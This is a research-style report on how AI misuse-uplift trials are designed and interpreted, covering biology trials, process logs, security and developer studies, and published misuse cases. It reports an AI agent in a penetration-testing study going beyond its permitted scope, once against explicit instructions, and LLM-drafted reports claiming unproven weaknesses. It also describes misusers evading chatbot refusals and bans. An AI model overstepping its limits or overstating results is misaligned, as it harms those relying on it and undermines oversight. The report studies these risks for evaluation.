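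Researchers have made something close to a placebo for AI tools that supposedly work in the background. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human–Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave people word puzzles and falsely told them that an AI system was adapting the task to support them. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, those who believed they had support expected to do better, and afterward still believed they had done better. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is a correlation, and people who are good at puzzles may expect to do well.

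Low expectations are hard to create. In a 2024 experiment by Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, people had to tell letters apart quickly. The researchers told some that an AI system would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it, but again there was no AI. Both groups expected to do well, and tended to do slightly better with the sham system than without it. Warning volunteers that a chatbot is unreliable may therefore do little to lower their expectations.

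Expectations can affect caution too. In *The Placebo Effect of Human Augmentation* (2023), 30 people played a card game, sometimes while connected to a device that supposedly sharpened their thinking. The device did nothing, but people who expected more from it took more risks.

These tasks were short and simple. A sham chatbot would fail at the first question, so researchers studying chatbots would need a substitute that can hold a conversation. This could be an older model that writes fluently but is weak in biology. Volunteers would start with similar expectations whichever model they had, but over several weeks many would notice the older model's bad answers.

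Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that hid from participants which AI model they were using. The company tested whether Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, would help novices more than the Chinese model Kimi K3. Ten people used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with each model given an alias. The participants had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model, and an expert graded the plans.

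The median score was zero in both groups. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

The aliases made it harder for a model's reputation to affect the comparison, because participants could not easily tell which product they had. The blinding was only partial, since everyone knew they were using AI. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift over using the internet alone. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The zeros only weakly support that conclusion, because five hours of hypothetical planning may have bored participants, or the grading may have missed partial progress. The company excluded one further person who did not finish,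 which is reasonable for comparing plans but removes someone who may have given up.

### Effort and belief in the Active Site trial

The Cambridge trial lasted much longer and had a control group. The volunteers knew which group they were in, but Hong and colleagues hid this from almost everyone who handled the results. Each volunteer had a secret code and a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf". Two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. This kept graders from favoring either group, but it could not affect the volunteers' expectations.

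Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

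Volunteers' ratings of their own effort give little evidence that either group tried much harder than the other. Average effort was 5.7 in both groups in the first week. By the eighth week, it was 5.4 in the internet group and 5.1 in the AI group. Given how much individuals varied, the true gap that week could be as large as one point. Volunteers rated only the tasks they had reported working on, so the ratings could miss someone who avoided a task altogether.

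Other results also suggest that the internet group did not give up. Twelve of its 76 members left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of 77 in the AI group. The first task was measuring small volumes of liquid. Internet group members who passed it needed a median of eight attempts, compared with five in the AI group, so they kept trying after many failures.

But more people in the AI group started the later tasks, and that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A chatbot may have made it easier to work out where to begin. The internet group may also have put off tasks that looked hopeless. Chat logs and search histories could help distinguish these explanations.

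Between weeks 2 and 8, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs became less convinced that they were helping. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLMs fell short of what volunteers needed. The group without LLMs may also have been influenced by a four-hour course on using LLMs, which every volunteer took before the random assignment. They had learned about a tool that they then could not use, so they could easily blame its absence when their work went badly.

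If sham effects depend on hope, they should fade as people find out what a chatbot can do. People may be at their most hopeful during a five-hour trial, but an eight-week trial gives them time to become disappointed.

Unequal effort probably did not hide a large benefit in Cambridge. For a true ratio of 2 to appear as 0.79, the AI group's success rate would have had to fall to about 40% of its true value while the internet group's stayed the same. The effort ratings do not suggest such a large difference between the groups. Chance is a simpler explanation, because there were only nine successes in total and the result is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

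### What a real misuser would not share with these volunteers

Several conditions in the Cambridge trial differed from those a real misuser would face, and could have changed the ratio:

| In the trial | For a real misuser | Possible error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, even when the work failed | No wage, and expenses to cover | Too low, if AI keeps people going who would otherwise quit |
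| No study outside the sessions | Free to study at any time | Could be in either direction |
| No email, messages or forum posts | Free to ask other people, at the risk of exposure | Too high, if AI partly replaces human advice |
| LLMs without the filters that block dangerous answers | Possible refusals and monitoring | Too high |
| An end date after eight weeks | Often no fixed deadline | Too high, if AI mainly saves time |

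The deadline may have affected the results for growing cells, because the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Given a few more weeks, some of the internet group might have caught up.

The pay may have encouraged attendance more than success. Hong and colleagues say volunteers received the bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which could mean staying until the end. If so, a volunteer who attended every day and failed every task would have earned as much as one who succeeded. Experiments that pay students for correct answers suggest that rewarding success can raise effort, at least on tests where many people would otherwise stop trying.

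The researchers could not have monitored what people read or which chatbots they used at home, so the ban on outside study made the comparison cleaner. But it also removed one of the clearest signs of motivation, because someone who badly wants to succeed will probably think about the problem at night and return with something new to try.

### Novices who did worse than the AI alone

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift on tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, for an uplift ratio of about 3.4. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the chances of being right with the chances of being wrong.)

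Low effort could explain part of a ratio that large, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. People without AI would have had to achieve less than a third of what they were capable of while people with AI did their best. Ten participants switched between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability. But someone who knows they will have AI for the next question may give up sooner on this one. Scores with AI usually rose as people spent more time on a question, while scores without AI changed little, perhaps because people were stuck or had stopped trying.

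Most participants who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to work hard.

The novices often scored lower with an LLM than the LLM did alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 0.253 with an LLM, while the best LLM scored 0.492 alone. On another set of biology questions, they scored 0.422 and the best LLM scored 0.605. The novices beat the best LLM on a broad exam called Humanity's Last Exam, by 0.278 to 0.211, but a few participants had noticed that its questions were available online.

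This comparison is possible because the study also tested AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial include this condition, alongside people working alone and people working with AI. Without the AI-only condition, researchers cannot tell whether assisted volunteers got everything they could from the system, and these novices evidently did not. About 83% tried to check the LLMs' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different LLMs. Those who deferred more to the LLMs tended to do better.

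Some participants may have held back because they thought the study was testing them. A participant who feels that copying an LLM's answer would be cheating may change it to show some thought of her own, and make it worse. Someone intent on misuse wouldn't worry about cheating, but he might also lack the patience to compare several LLMs, which these participants were paid to spend time on.

### Expectations as a flaw or as part of real use

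The 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discussed how hard it is to hide AI from the people using it. They suggested hiding group assignments from graders and analysts, as the Cambridge team did, although this solves only part of the problem. According to the paper, researchers must then choose whether to interpret behavior that comes from expectations as a distortion or as a normal part of using AI. It does not describe the practitioners as taking opposite sides on this choice.

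Whether a volunteer's excitement about having the model should count in the estimate depends on what the trial is for. If a developer wants to know how much useful information the model provides, that excitement distorts the result. If a government wants to know what would happen after the model's release, the estimate should include some excitement, because many users will feel it. For misuse, a sensible test is whether the misuser would have the same expectation as the volunteer.

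Expectations also change with experience. One practitioner thought a person who had never used AI tools would gain little from them, but might succeed on the same task after six months of learning. Another complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they might do a few years after its release. A trial with hopeful beginners measures only how well they do today, and may measure that badly if their expectations are about to fall.

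The control group's expectations can damage the comparison. One practitioner warned that cheating is a bigger risk than in drug trials, because people can easily find a chatbot but usually can't obtain an experimental drug. Volunteers who believe that everyone else has a great advantage have more reason to break the rules. Some practitioners suggested an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to cheating without a penalty and researchers can exclude their data. This would work best if researchers also reported the results with those people included, since the volunteers who cheat may be the most determined.

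### Signaling the hypothesis on purpose

Researchers can reveal their hypothesis instead of hiding it, and measure how much participants respond. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They told some participants that they expected people given these instructions to do more of the measured behavior than usual, and told others that they expected less. If these hints change behavior at least as much as participants' own guesses about the hypothesis would, behavior unaffected by such guesses should lie between the two groups' results.

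Across 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, the two results differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers asked people outright to choose more or less as a favor, the gap grew to about 0.6. Ordinary guesses about a hypothesis may therefore matter little in short online experiments, but people will adjust their behavior if asked plainly enough.

An uplift trial could tell half of each group that the researchers expect AI to help a great deal, and the other half that they expect it to make little difference. These are invented success rates:

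| | Told AI will help a great deal | Told AI will make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 22% | 18% |
| Without AI | 8% | 12% |

With these figures, the ratio could be as low as 1.5 (18/12) or as high as 2.75 (22/8). The researchers could then say that AI helped regardless of what people thought the study was about, but that its effect might be anywhere in that range.

Such a trial would need to be very large, because reliably telling a success rate of 8% from one of 12% takes nearly 900 people in each half of the control group. A smaller trial could instead compare how often people in each half retry a failed step, since expectations should affect persistence before they affect success. The researchers would also have to avoid lying. Since they cannot sincerely hold both expectations, they could quote real forecasts from experts who disagree.

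This method estimates only how large the effect of guessing what the researchers expect could be. Two groups given opposite hints could behave identically and still both try less hard than someone motivated by a cause.

### Personas, crossover designs and proxy tasks

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to motivate participants by giving each one the life history, path to radicalization and motives of an imagined attacker. This may help people choose plausible goals, but it is less likely to make them care about the outcome. Some may forget the role, just as most participants in the empathy test forgot its imagined stakes. A dramatic persona also reveals to participants what the researchers are worried about.

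In that study, one group planned without the AI model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Another group planned without the model and then went home. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day could come from the model or from having more time. People who knew that help was coming could also have done less on the first day. The researchers could check this by comparing the two groups' first-day plans, when neither had the model. If the group expecting the model did worse, anticipation would be a likely cause.

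*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define the population they want to learn about separately from the people they tested, and state where their findings should not be extrapolated. In a misuse trial, that statement should cover motives as well as education and experience. The guidelines also recommend collecting data on how AI changes behavior. Researchers could collect some of this data by asking both groups each week what they expect and whether they plan to continue.

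Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a more worrying one. They suggest scoring how similar two tasks are on 18 features, such as complexity, the materials needed and how easily others could detect the activity. The list is only an example, but none of its features describes why a person is doing the task. Two tasks could therefore score as almost identical even if one person is working for an hourly wage and the other for a cause. Researchers could use harmless projects to test how much motivation matters. For instance, they could check whether AI helps paid volunteers by the same proportion as hobbyists who already want to grow a particular organism at home.

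## Chat logs, screen recordings and keystrokes from AI uplift trials

In the Cambridge trial, more people with chatbots than without them started the later tasks. Success rates can't show why, but records of what people did each day might. Computers can collect these records, called process data, without interrupting anyone, which avoids some of the problems of asking people to think aloud. Researchers still have to infer why people did what they did.

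### What each record captures and misses

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Questions to the AI system and its answers | Whether the person read, believed or followed an answer |
| Search history | Search terms and the pages a person opened | What the person learned from a page |
| Screen recording | The order of actions on the computer | Anything away from the screen, such as work at a laboratory bench |
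| Keystroke log | Each key press and its time, including text deleted before sending | Why the person paused or changed the text |
| Laboratory notebook | The materials and steps a person wrote down | Steps the person forgot or left out |

The records are more useful together. If a chatbot recommends the wrong material, the chat log contains the recommendation, the search history may show whether the volunteer checked it, and her notebook may show whether she used it. Hong and colleagues kept all three in Cambridge. They also used monitoring software to track which programs and windows people had open, but the volunteers did much of their work by hand, which the software could not record.

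Keystroke logs are the most detailed of the three. *Cognitive Writing Process Characteristics in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a program that records every key press and mouse movement to the millisecond, then calculates the pauses between them. In an uplift trial, such a log could show a question a volunteer typed and then deleted, perhaps for fear of looking foolish.

### From raw events to claims about thinking

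A raw log is a list of timestamped events. Researchers turn the events into an indicator, such as the number of pauses longer than ten minutes, and use it to support a claim, such as that a volunteer had lost interest.

Mistakes can enter before anyone calculates an indicator. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) warns that raw logs mix people's actions with events that the computer generates by itself. Real clicks can also mislead. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* removed about 17% of the 85,848 events logged in a test because some people had clicked through pages only to reach other pages, and those brief visits could have looked like a lack of effort.

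It is harder to check whether an indicator supports the claim based on it. *Assessment of Collaborative Problem Solving Based on Process Stream Data* separates direct indicators, such as a correct answer, from those that researchers infer from a sequence of actions, and argues that the inferred ones need rigorous evaluation. Goldhammer and colleagues (2021), in *From byproduct to design factor*, similarly argue that researchers using log data from large international tests must validate how they intend to interpret and use each process indicator. The *Standards* require the same for test scores.

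A long pause in a log is hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot answers a volunteer's question at 10:14, and she doesn't touch the computer again until 10:26. Researchers have interpreted pauses like this in very different ways. *Investigating Planning and Non-Targeted Exploration in PIAAC 2012*, which used data from an international test of adults' skills, included a measure called "longest duration" in its study of planning. The Alzheimer's study treats pauses in writing as time spent retrieving ideas and words. According to *Demand-Sensitive Time Allocation in Digital Reading*, a long response time can reflect deeper thought, hesitation, difficulty understanding the text or unproductive dwelling. The time before someone's first click on a question may include both reading and solving, according to *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*. A volunteer in a laboratory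 may also have left the computer to do what the chatbot suggested.

To validate the pause as a sign of low effort, researchers could film a sample of pauses and have coders classify what people were doing. These are invented results for 100 long pauses in each group:

| Activity during the pause | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working at the bench | 50 | 50 |
| Reading | 35 | 15 |
| Nothing related to the task | 15 | 35 |

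People with AI were off task in 15% of their long pauses and people without it in 35%, so treating every long pause as disengagement would usually be wrong. Counting pauses would also hide this difference and suggest that both groups tried equally hard. Researchers would have to repeat the check if they changed the chatbot, since a model that writes longer answers could cause longer pauses. *Identifying Mixture Components From Large-Scale Keystroke Log Data* recommends basing the analysis of logs on a model of how people think during the task, so researchers would at least have to state in advance what they expect a pause to mean.

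### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In Cambridge, requests for materials turned out to be a misleading indicator of success, though they seemed much simpler to interpret than pauses. One task required volunteers to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list, choose a suitable method for joining them, and then join them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues tracked whether people requested the correct materials. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 60 requested materials, and the researchers judged that 56 of them had requested the correct ones, but only 12 people completed the task. Most of the others therefore seemed to know what to use but lack the practical skill.

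Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio then examined the volunteers' chat logs and notebooks. As Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, and the correct ones were only some of them. A volunteer who could not decide, and so asked for half the list, could have counted as correct. The researchers therefore recoded each person according to what they had used in their last attempt:

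| People with LLMs | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right DNA | 56 (requested it) | 33 (used it) |
| Also used the right method | Not coded separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%). After the recoding, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 used the wrong DNA or the wrong method in their last attempt. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed, so a lack of practical skill was a barrier too.

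In the chat logs, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice, which helps explain the wrong choices. Mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they were much worse at handling poorly written questions.

The reanalysis doesn't change who succeeded, so the trial's main result is still that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not significantly increase completion. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which still seems reasonable for those models. But the reanalysis does change the likely explanation for the result, and therefore how far it applies to newer models. Many people failed after making a wrong choice that required no laboratory skill, and a chatbot that gets this choice right could help them a great deal.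 A more accurate chatbot might have made little difference if nearly all the failures had come from poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with more advanced LLMs could find greater uplift.

The 41% figure may overestimate how well everyone would have done with the right plan, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Using only the last attempt also means that someone who started with the right DNA, made a handling mistake and then switched to the wrong DNA would count as having chosen badly. The counts cover only the people with LLMs, so we can't tell from them whether the internet group chose any better.

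The same indicator affects the finding that people with LLMs were ahead at nearly every step, because requesting the correct materials was one of those steps. If chatbots encouraged people to request more pieces of DNA, some of their lead at that step could come from requesting more pieces rather than choosing better ones.

### How much the volunteers used their chatbots

Volunteers with LLMs sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes in a four-hour session. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that LLMs process. A script counted the prompts, so "thanks" would have counted as much as a detailed question.

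Hong and colleagues report that 40% of these volunteers never uploaded an image, but the count leaves out images sent to Claude, whose data did not include uploaded files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all LLM use, so some of the 40% may have sent images only to Claude. Those who sent none seem to have missed an opportunity, because a photograph could help a chatbot spot a problem that a novice cannot describe.

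Neither heavier LLM use nor more images significantly predicted who succeeded at growing cells. The estimate for LLM use is very uncertain. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with about 1.39 times the odds of success, with a plausible range from 0.71 to 2.73. Volunteers also chose how much to use the LLMs, so if those who were struggling asked more questions, heavy use could look useless even if the answers helped.

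A chat log is also a poor measure of effort because it leaves out time spent on other resources, such as watching demonstrations on YouTube. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

### Observers in the laboratory at Los Alamos

A person in the room can notice problems that software doesn't detect. In their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues kept ten laboratory employees apart and watched them work. Early tests used a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech, which often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A chat log would contain the instruction, but a reader who had never seen the equipment might not realize it was impossible to follow. In the final version of the study, which used a different model, people said its answers were so detailed that they slowed the work down.

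Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. But an expert offered help to anyone who was stuck, which could include writing another prompt, so a good prompt in a chat log might partly reflect the expert's help. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that, because of this help, the success of the group without AI does not show how easy the procedure was.

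Even these totals depend on how success is measured. The researchers judged progress mainly by whether bacteria grew overnight. One person in each group passed every stage, but the final test did not confirm that they had made the intended product. If only confirmed results count, three of the five people with AI succeeded and two of the five without it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues advise researchers to document how participants interact with the AI system rather than infer what they are thinking or feeling. This includes recording the prompts participants use and whether they type, speak or show the system something. They also recommend recording the number and types of mistakes at each stage, and having several observers take notes independently. Observers can more easily agree that a volunteer asked the same question three times than that she was frustrated.

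The advice is sound for collecting data, but someone still has to interpret the records to learn whether a volunteer failed for lack of effort. If researchers keep their observations separate from their interpretations, others can at least check whether another explanation fits.

### Security testers who went outside the permitted scope

In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 security testers spent eight hours looking for weaknesses in a mock company network. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent that could run commands itself. Everyone received the same instructions about which parts of the network they were allowed to test, and the researchers recorded their screens.

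People with AI scored an average of 66 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 27 for people without it, for an uplift ratio of about 2.5. They also broke the limits far more often:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total actions outside it | 505 | 8 |

Four people took 87% of the AI group's out-of-scope actions. Without those four and their matched partners, the comparison is still 11 of 16 against 2 of 16, so a few extreme cases do not explain the difference between the groups.

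The AI system clearly caused some of these actions. When Yu and colleagues ran the same system by itself, it acted outside the scope 73 times. In one participant's session, it found a new part of the network and tested it without instruction. In another, it went outside the scope even though the participant had explicitly told it to stay within the permitted networks.

People also contributed to the out-of-scope actions. One participant picked an out-of-scope target from the AI system's suggestions. The system treated this choice as permission and continued even after identifying the target as outside the original scope. Another participant refused similar suggestions, and the system did not carry them out. Sixteen of the 20 people with AI had fewer out-of-scope actions than the system had alone. This suggests that supervision helped, but the comparison is weak because the system ran alone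 only once.

Both groups worked in the same kind of isolated network, and 18 of the 20 people without AI stayed within the scope, so knowing that the network was a test cannot explain the difference by itself. But that knowledge may have made the AI users less watchful, because someone who knows that no real company can be harmed has less reason to check every command an agent runs. The study could not test this because it had no comparison with real work.

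Yu and colleagues' survey suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. Among 60 security testers who usually gave an AI system a whole goal to pursue, 43% said that straying beyond the scope or safety limits was among their most frequent problems with LLMs, compared with one of the 18 who used AI only for small pieces of the work.

The AI users most likely went outside the scope more because the AI system tended to do so and many people did not stop it. They also had more opportunities, since 13 of them got into the internal network, compared with three people without AI. That access was probably not the main reason, because the system working alone went outside the scope 73 times without ever getting into the internal network.

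A screen recording of a forbidden command does not always show whose idea the command was, so the researchers had to read what came before it. Experts coded 1,131 human interventions from more than 100,000 log records, with fairly good agreement (kappa between 0.71 and 0.89).

The records also helped experts check the participants' reports. The AI group had prepared all of its reports with LLMs, and the experts rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses in them. In one case, an LLM had written that an attacker could take over an account, although nobody had demonstrated this. An uplift trial that graded only the written reports could therefore overstate what people achieved with AI.

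### Software developers who thought they were faster

People can also be wrong about how much an AI system has helped them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and others, 2025). Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

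Before the study, participants expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterward they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR's researchers labeled 143 hours of the recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. The recordings do not show why developers felt faster with AI. Perhaps waiting for an AI system is less tiring than writing code, and they mistook less effort for less time. The reported working times could contain errors, but developers who thought AI was saving them time would be more likely to underreport their time with it than to overreport it.

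These developers were doing real work, so a lack of real consequences cannot explain their mistake. A volunteer's belief that a chatbot helped her is therefore weak evidence of uplift, even if she took the trial seriously.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported on a second experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first experiment were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

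Screen recordings cannot show this kind of selection, because there are no recordings of tasks that people never submit. METR also found it harder to measure how long each task took when developers ran several AI agents at once. An uplift trial can likewise lose information about tasks that volunteers avoid because they expect them to be unpleasant without AI, so researchers should record which tasks people chose not to attempt and ask them why.

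### Effort, rule breaking and intent

Logs can show whether a volunteer changes her approach after a setback, which is better evidence of effort than the number of prompts she sends. Researchers should decide which patterns count as low effort before they see the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to see low effort in everyone who failed.

Researchers can detect rule breaking more easily on a computer they monitor. They can compare the addresses a participant contacted with a list of permitted ones, or look for attempts to open a blocked chatbot. They cannot see what a participant does at home on her own phone. Hong and colleagues learned of the internet group's occasional AI use from an exit survey.

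Logs can also show where the idea for a shortcut came from. If a volunteer in the invented security exercise sorted the files by date, the chat log might show that the AI system had suggested it. The researchers would still need to ask her whether she thought a real company's files would have the same flaw.

Intent is much harder to infer. A student, a safety researcher and a would-be attacker could all ask a chatbot the same question about a virus. In an uplift trial, researchers tell people to attempt the task, so a suspicious request may show only that a volunteer is following instructions. Researchers also can't tell from a volunteer's log how she would behave if she wanted to hurt someone.

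People who know they are being recorded may be less willing to cheat, or too embarrassed to ask a basic question. Embarrassment could affect people with AI more, because their questions are recorded, while people without AI can keep much of their confusion to themselves. If it stops people from asking questions that would have helped them, the trial will underestimate uplift. A misuser who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no researcher watching him, though one who uses a company's chatbot may have a stronger reason than a trial participant to hide what he wants.

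The effect of recording may fade. The Tanzanian doctors returned to roughly their usual standard of care within 10 to 15 observed consultations, and volunteers in an eight-week trial could get used to monitoring software too. Recording also does not guarantee that participants will follow the rules. Yu's participants knew they were being recorded, and most of those with AI still went outside the scope.

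To measure the effect of knowing about the recording, researchers could remind a randomly chosen half of each group about it at the start of every session. Everyone would have consented to being recorded, since recording people in secret would be unethical. If the reminders led people with AI to ask fewer basic questions and succeed less often, awareness of the recording would be reducing the measured uplift.

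## What records of real misuse show about how misusers behave

AI companies hold logs of real attempts to misuse their systems, similar to the logs that trials collect from volunteers. Companies have published summaries of some of these cases, and prosecutors have described attackers who consulted chatbots. These records are rare evidence about the people whom trial volunteers stand in for. However, the biology cases involve people whose intent is unknown, and most of the people with clear harmful intent were planning other kinds of attack.

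### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons:

| Research | Persistence | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on a mosquito-borne virus | Operator of the platform involved returned within days of a ban | Platform hid its users' location |
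| Bird flu experiments | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Anonymous account and disguised location |
| Grant application on relatives of smallpox | About an hour | Access through a reseller |
| Venom molecules, with painkillers as a stated goal | Not described | Evaded a regional block |
| Redesign of toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Several projects with quarterly reports | Asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely |

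All the researchers were working scientists, so they had far more expertise than the novices in the Cambridge trial. They knew what to ask for, and used Claude for tasks such as planning studies, analyzing data and drafting applications.

Some also worked around refusals. The platform in the first case served dozens of life scientists, and after the ban its operator set it up to use more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimated that this researcher got limited, mainly clerical help. A trial that gave volunteers a strong model without safeguards would overstate the help someone in that position could get.

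Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It points out that skilled misusers can present their work as beneficial, and that scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Thousands of people worked for the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, and most thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Outside experts disagree about how alarming the cases are. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's findings before their release, called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz was more cautious. He said in an interview for *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that getting around access controls could be a sign of a secret weapons program, but that scientists might also just want the best tools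 for their careers.

Koblentz's caution seems justified, because a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide her location to use it for anything. This explains the request for vague descriptions less well, though the researcher may have been protecting unpublished work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

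### Hackers and weapons developers

Harmful intent is clearer in some of Anthropic's other cases. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for guided rockets. It gave several copies of Claude different roles and split its requests across sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. Within hours of an apparently failed test launch, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

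*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. It gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the AI system could help, and the possible harm. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which gives some support to testing non-experts in cyber trials. But Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the score does not measure whether attacks succeeded, so skill may matter more than the correlation suggests.

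OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that misusers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Each company therefore sees only part of what a misuser does. A person who seems to give up after a refusal may have switched to another company's model.

The companies have given different impressions of how much AI helps. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that misusers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" rather than gain new abilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic described individuals running hacking campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled people. Models improved a lot in between, but the companies also chose different cases to publish.

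### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Court and police records cover people who went on to attack, or tried to. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, describes several cases from 2025 and 2026. The attackers range from a decorated American special forces soldier to a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who used ChatGPT during six months of preparation and then stabbed three classmates. (Varga has an interest in the subject, having developed a system that monitors conversations with AI.)

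The Finnish boy ran hundreds of AI searches before the attack, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. A psychiatric evaluation found that he did not understand his actions or their consequences. An uplift trial is unlikely to include anyone like him, because its volunteers must give informed consent and follow safety rules.

Varga also describes the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account the previous year after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but the attacker opened another account and kept using the service. Like the return of the platform operator, this suggests that a ban may not stop a determined user.

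Other attackers had human help. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* says the bomber had researched explosives with an AI chat application in January. Three days later, an alleged accomplice came to stay for two weeks, and the two ran experiments in a garage. The alleged accomplice had also sent him materials, and paid for more shortly before the attack. No court tested these allegations because, KIRO 7 reported, the alleged accomplice died in custody the same month he was arrested.

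Indian investigators describe a larger group behind the car bomb that killed 11 people and the bomber near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. According to The Week (2026), the bomber had been rebuilding a militant network since early 2022, using false names and raising money. He chose the fort as a symbol of the Indian state but had not set a date, and allegedly panicked when police arrested several people in Srinagar. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that another member acted as the group's engineer, consulted ChatGPT, hid his purchases and repeatedly tested devices. According to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*, he also used YouTube, the resource that the Cambridge volunteers rated most helpful.

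Records of real misuse show that attackers consulted AI, but they seldom show whether it helped. In Tira, Israel, a 16-year-old allegedly asked ChatGPT about possible attacks before trying to stab police officers. The AI Incident Database (2026) notes that public reports do not establish what ChatGPT answered or whether the answers made any difference.

None of these cases involves a novice who clearly intended harm and used AI to try to make a biological weapon, which is the situation trials like the one in Cambridge are meant to represent.

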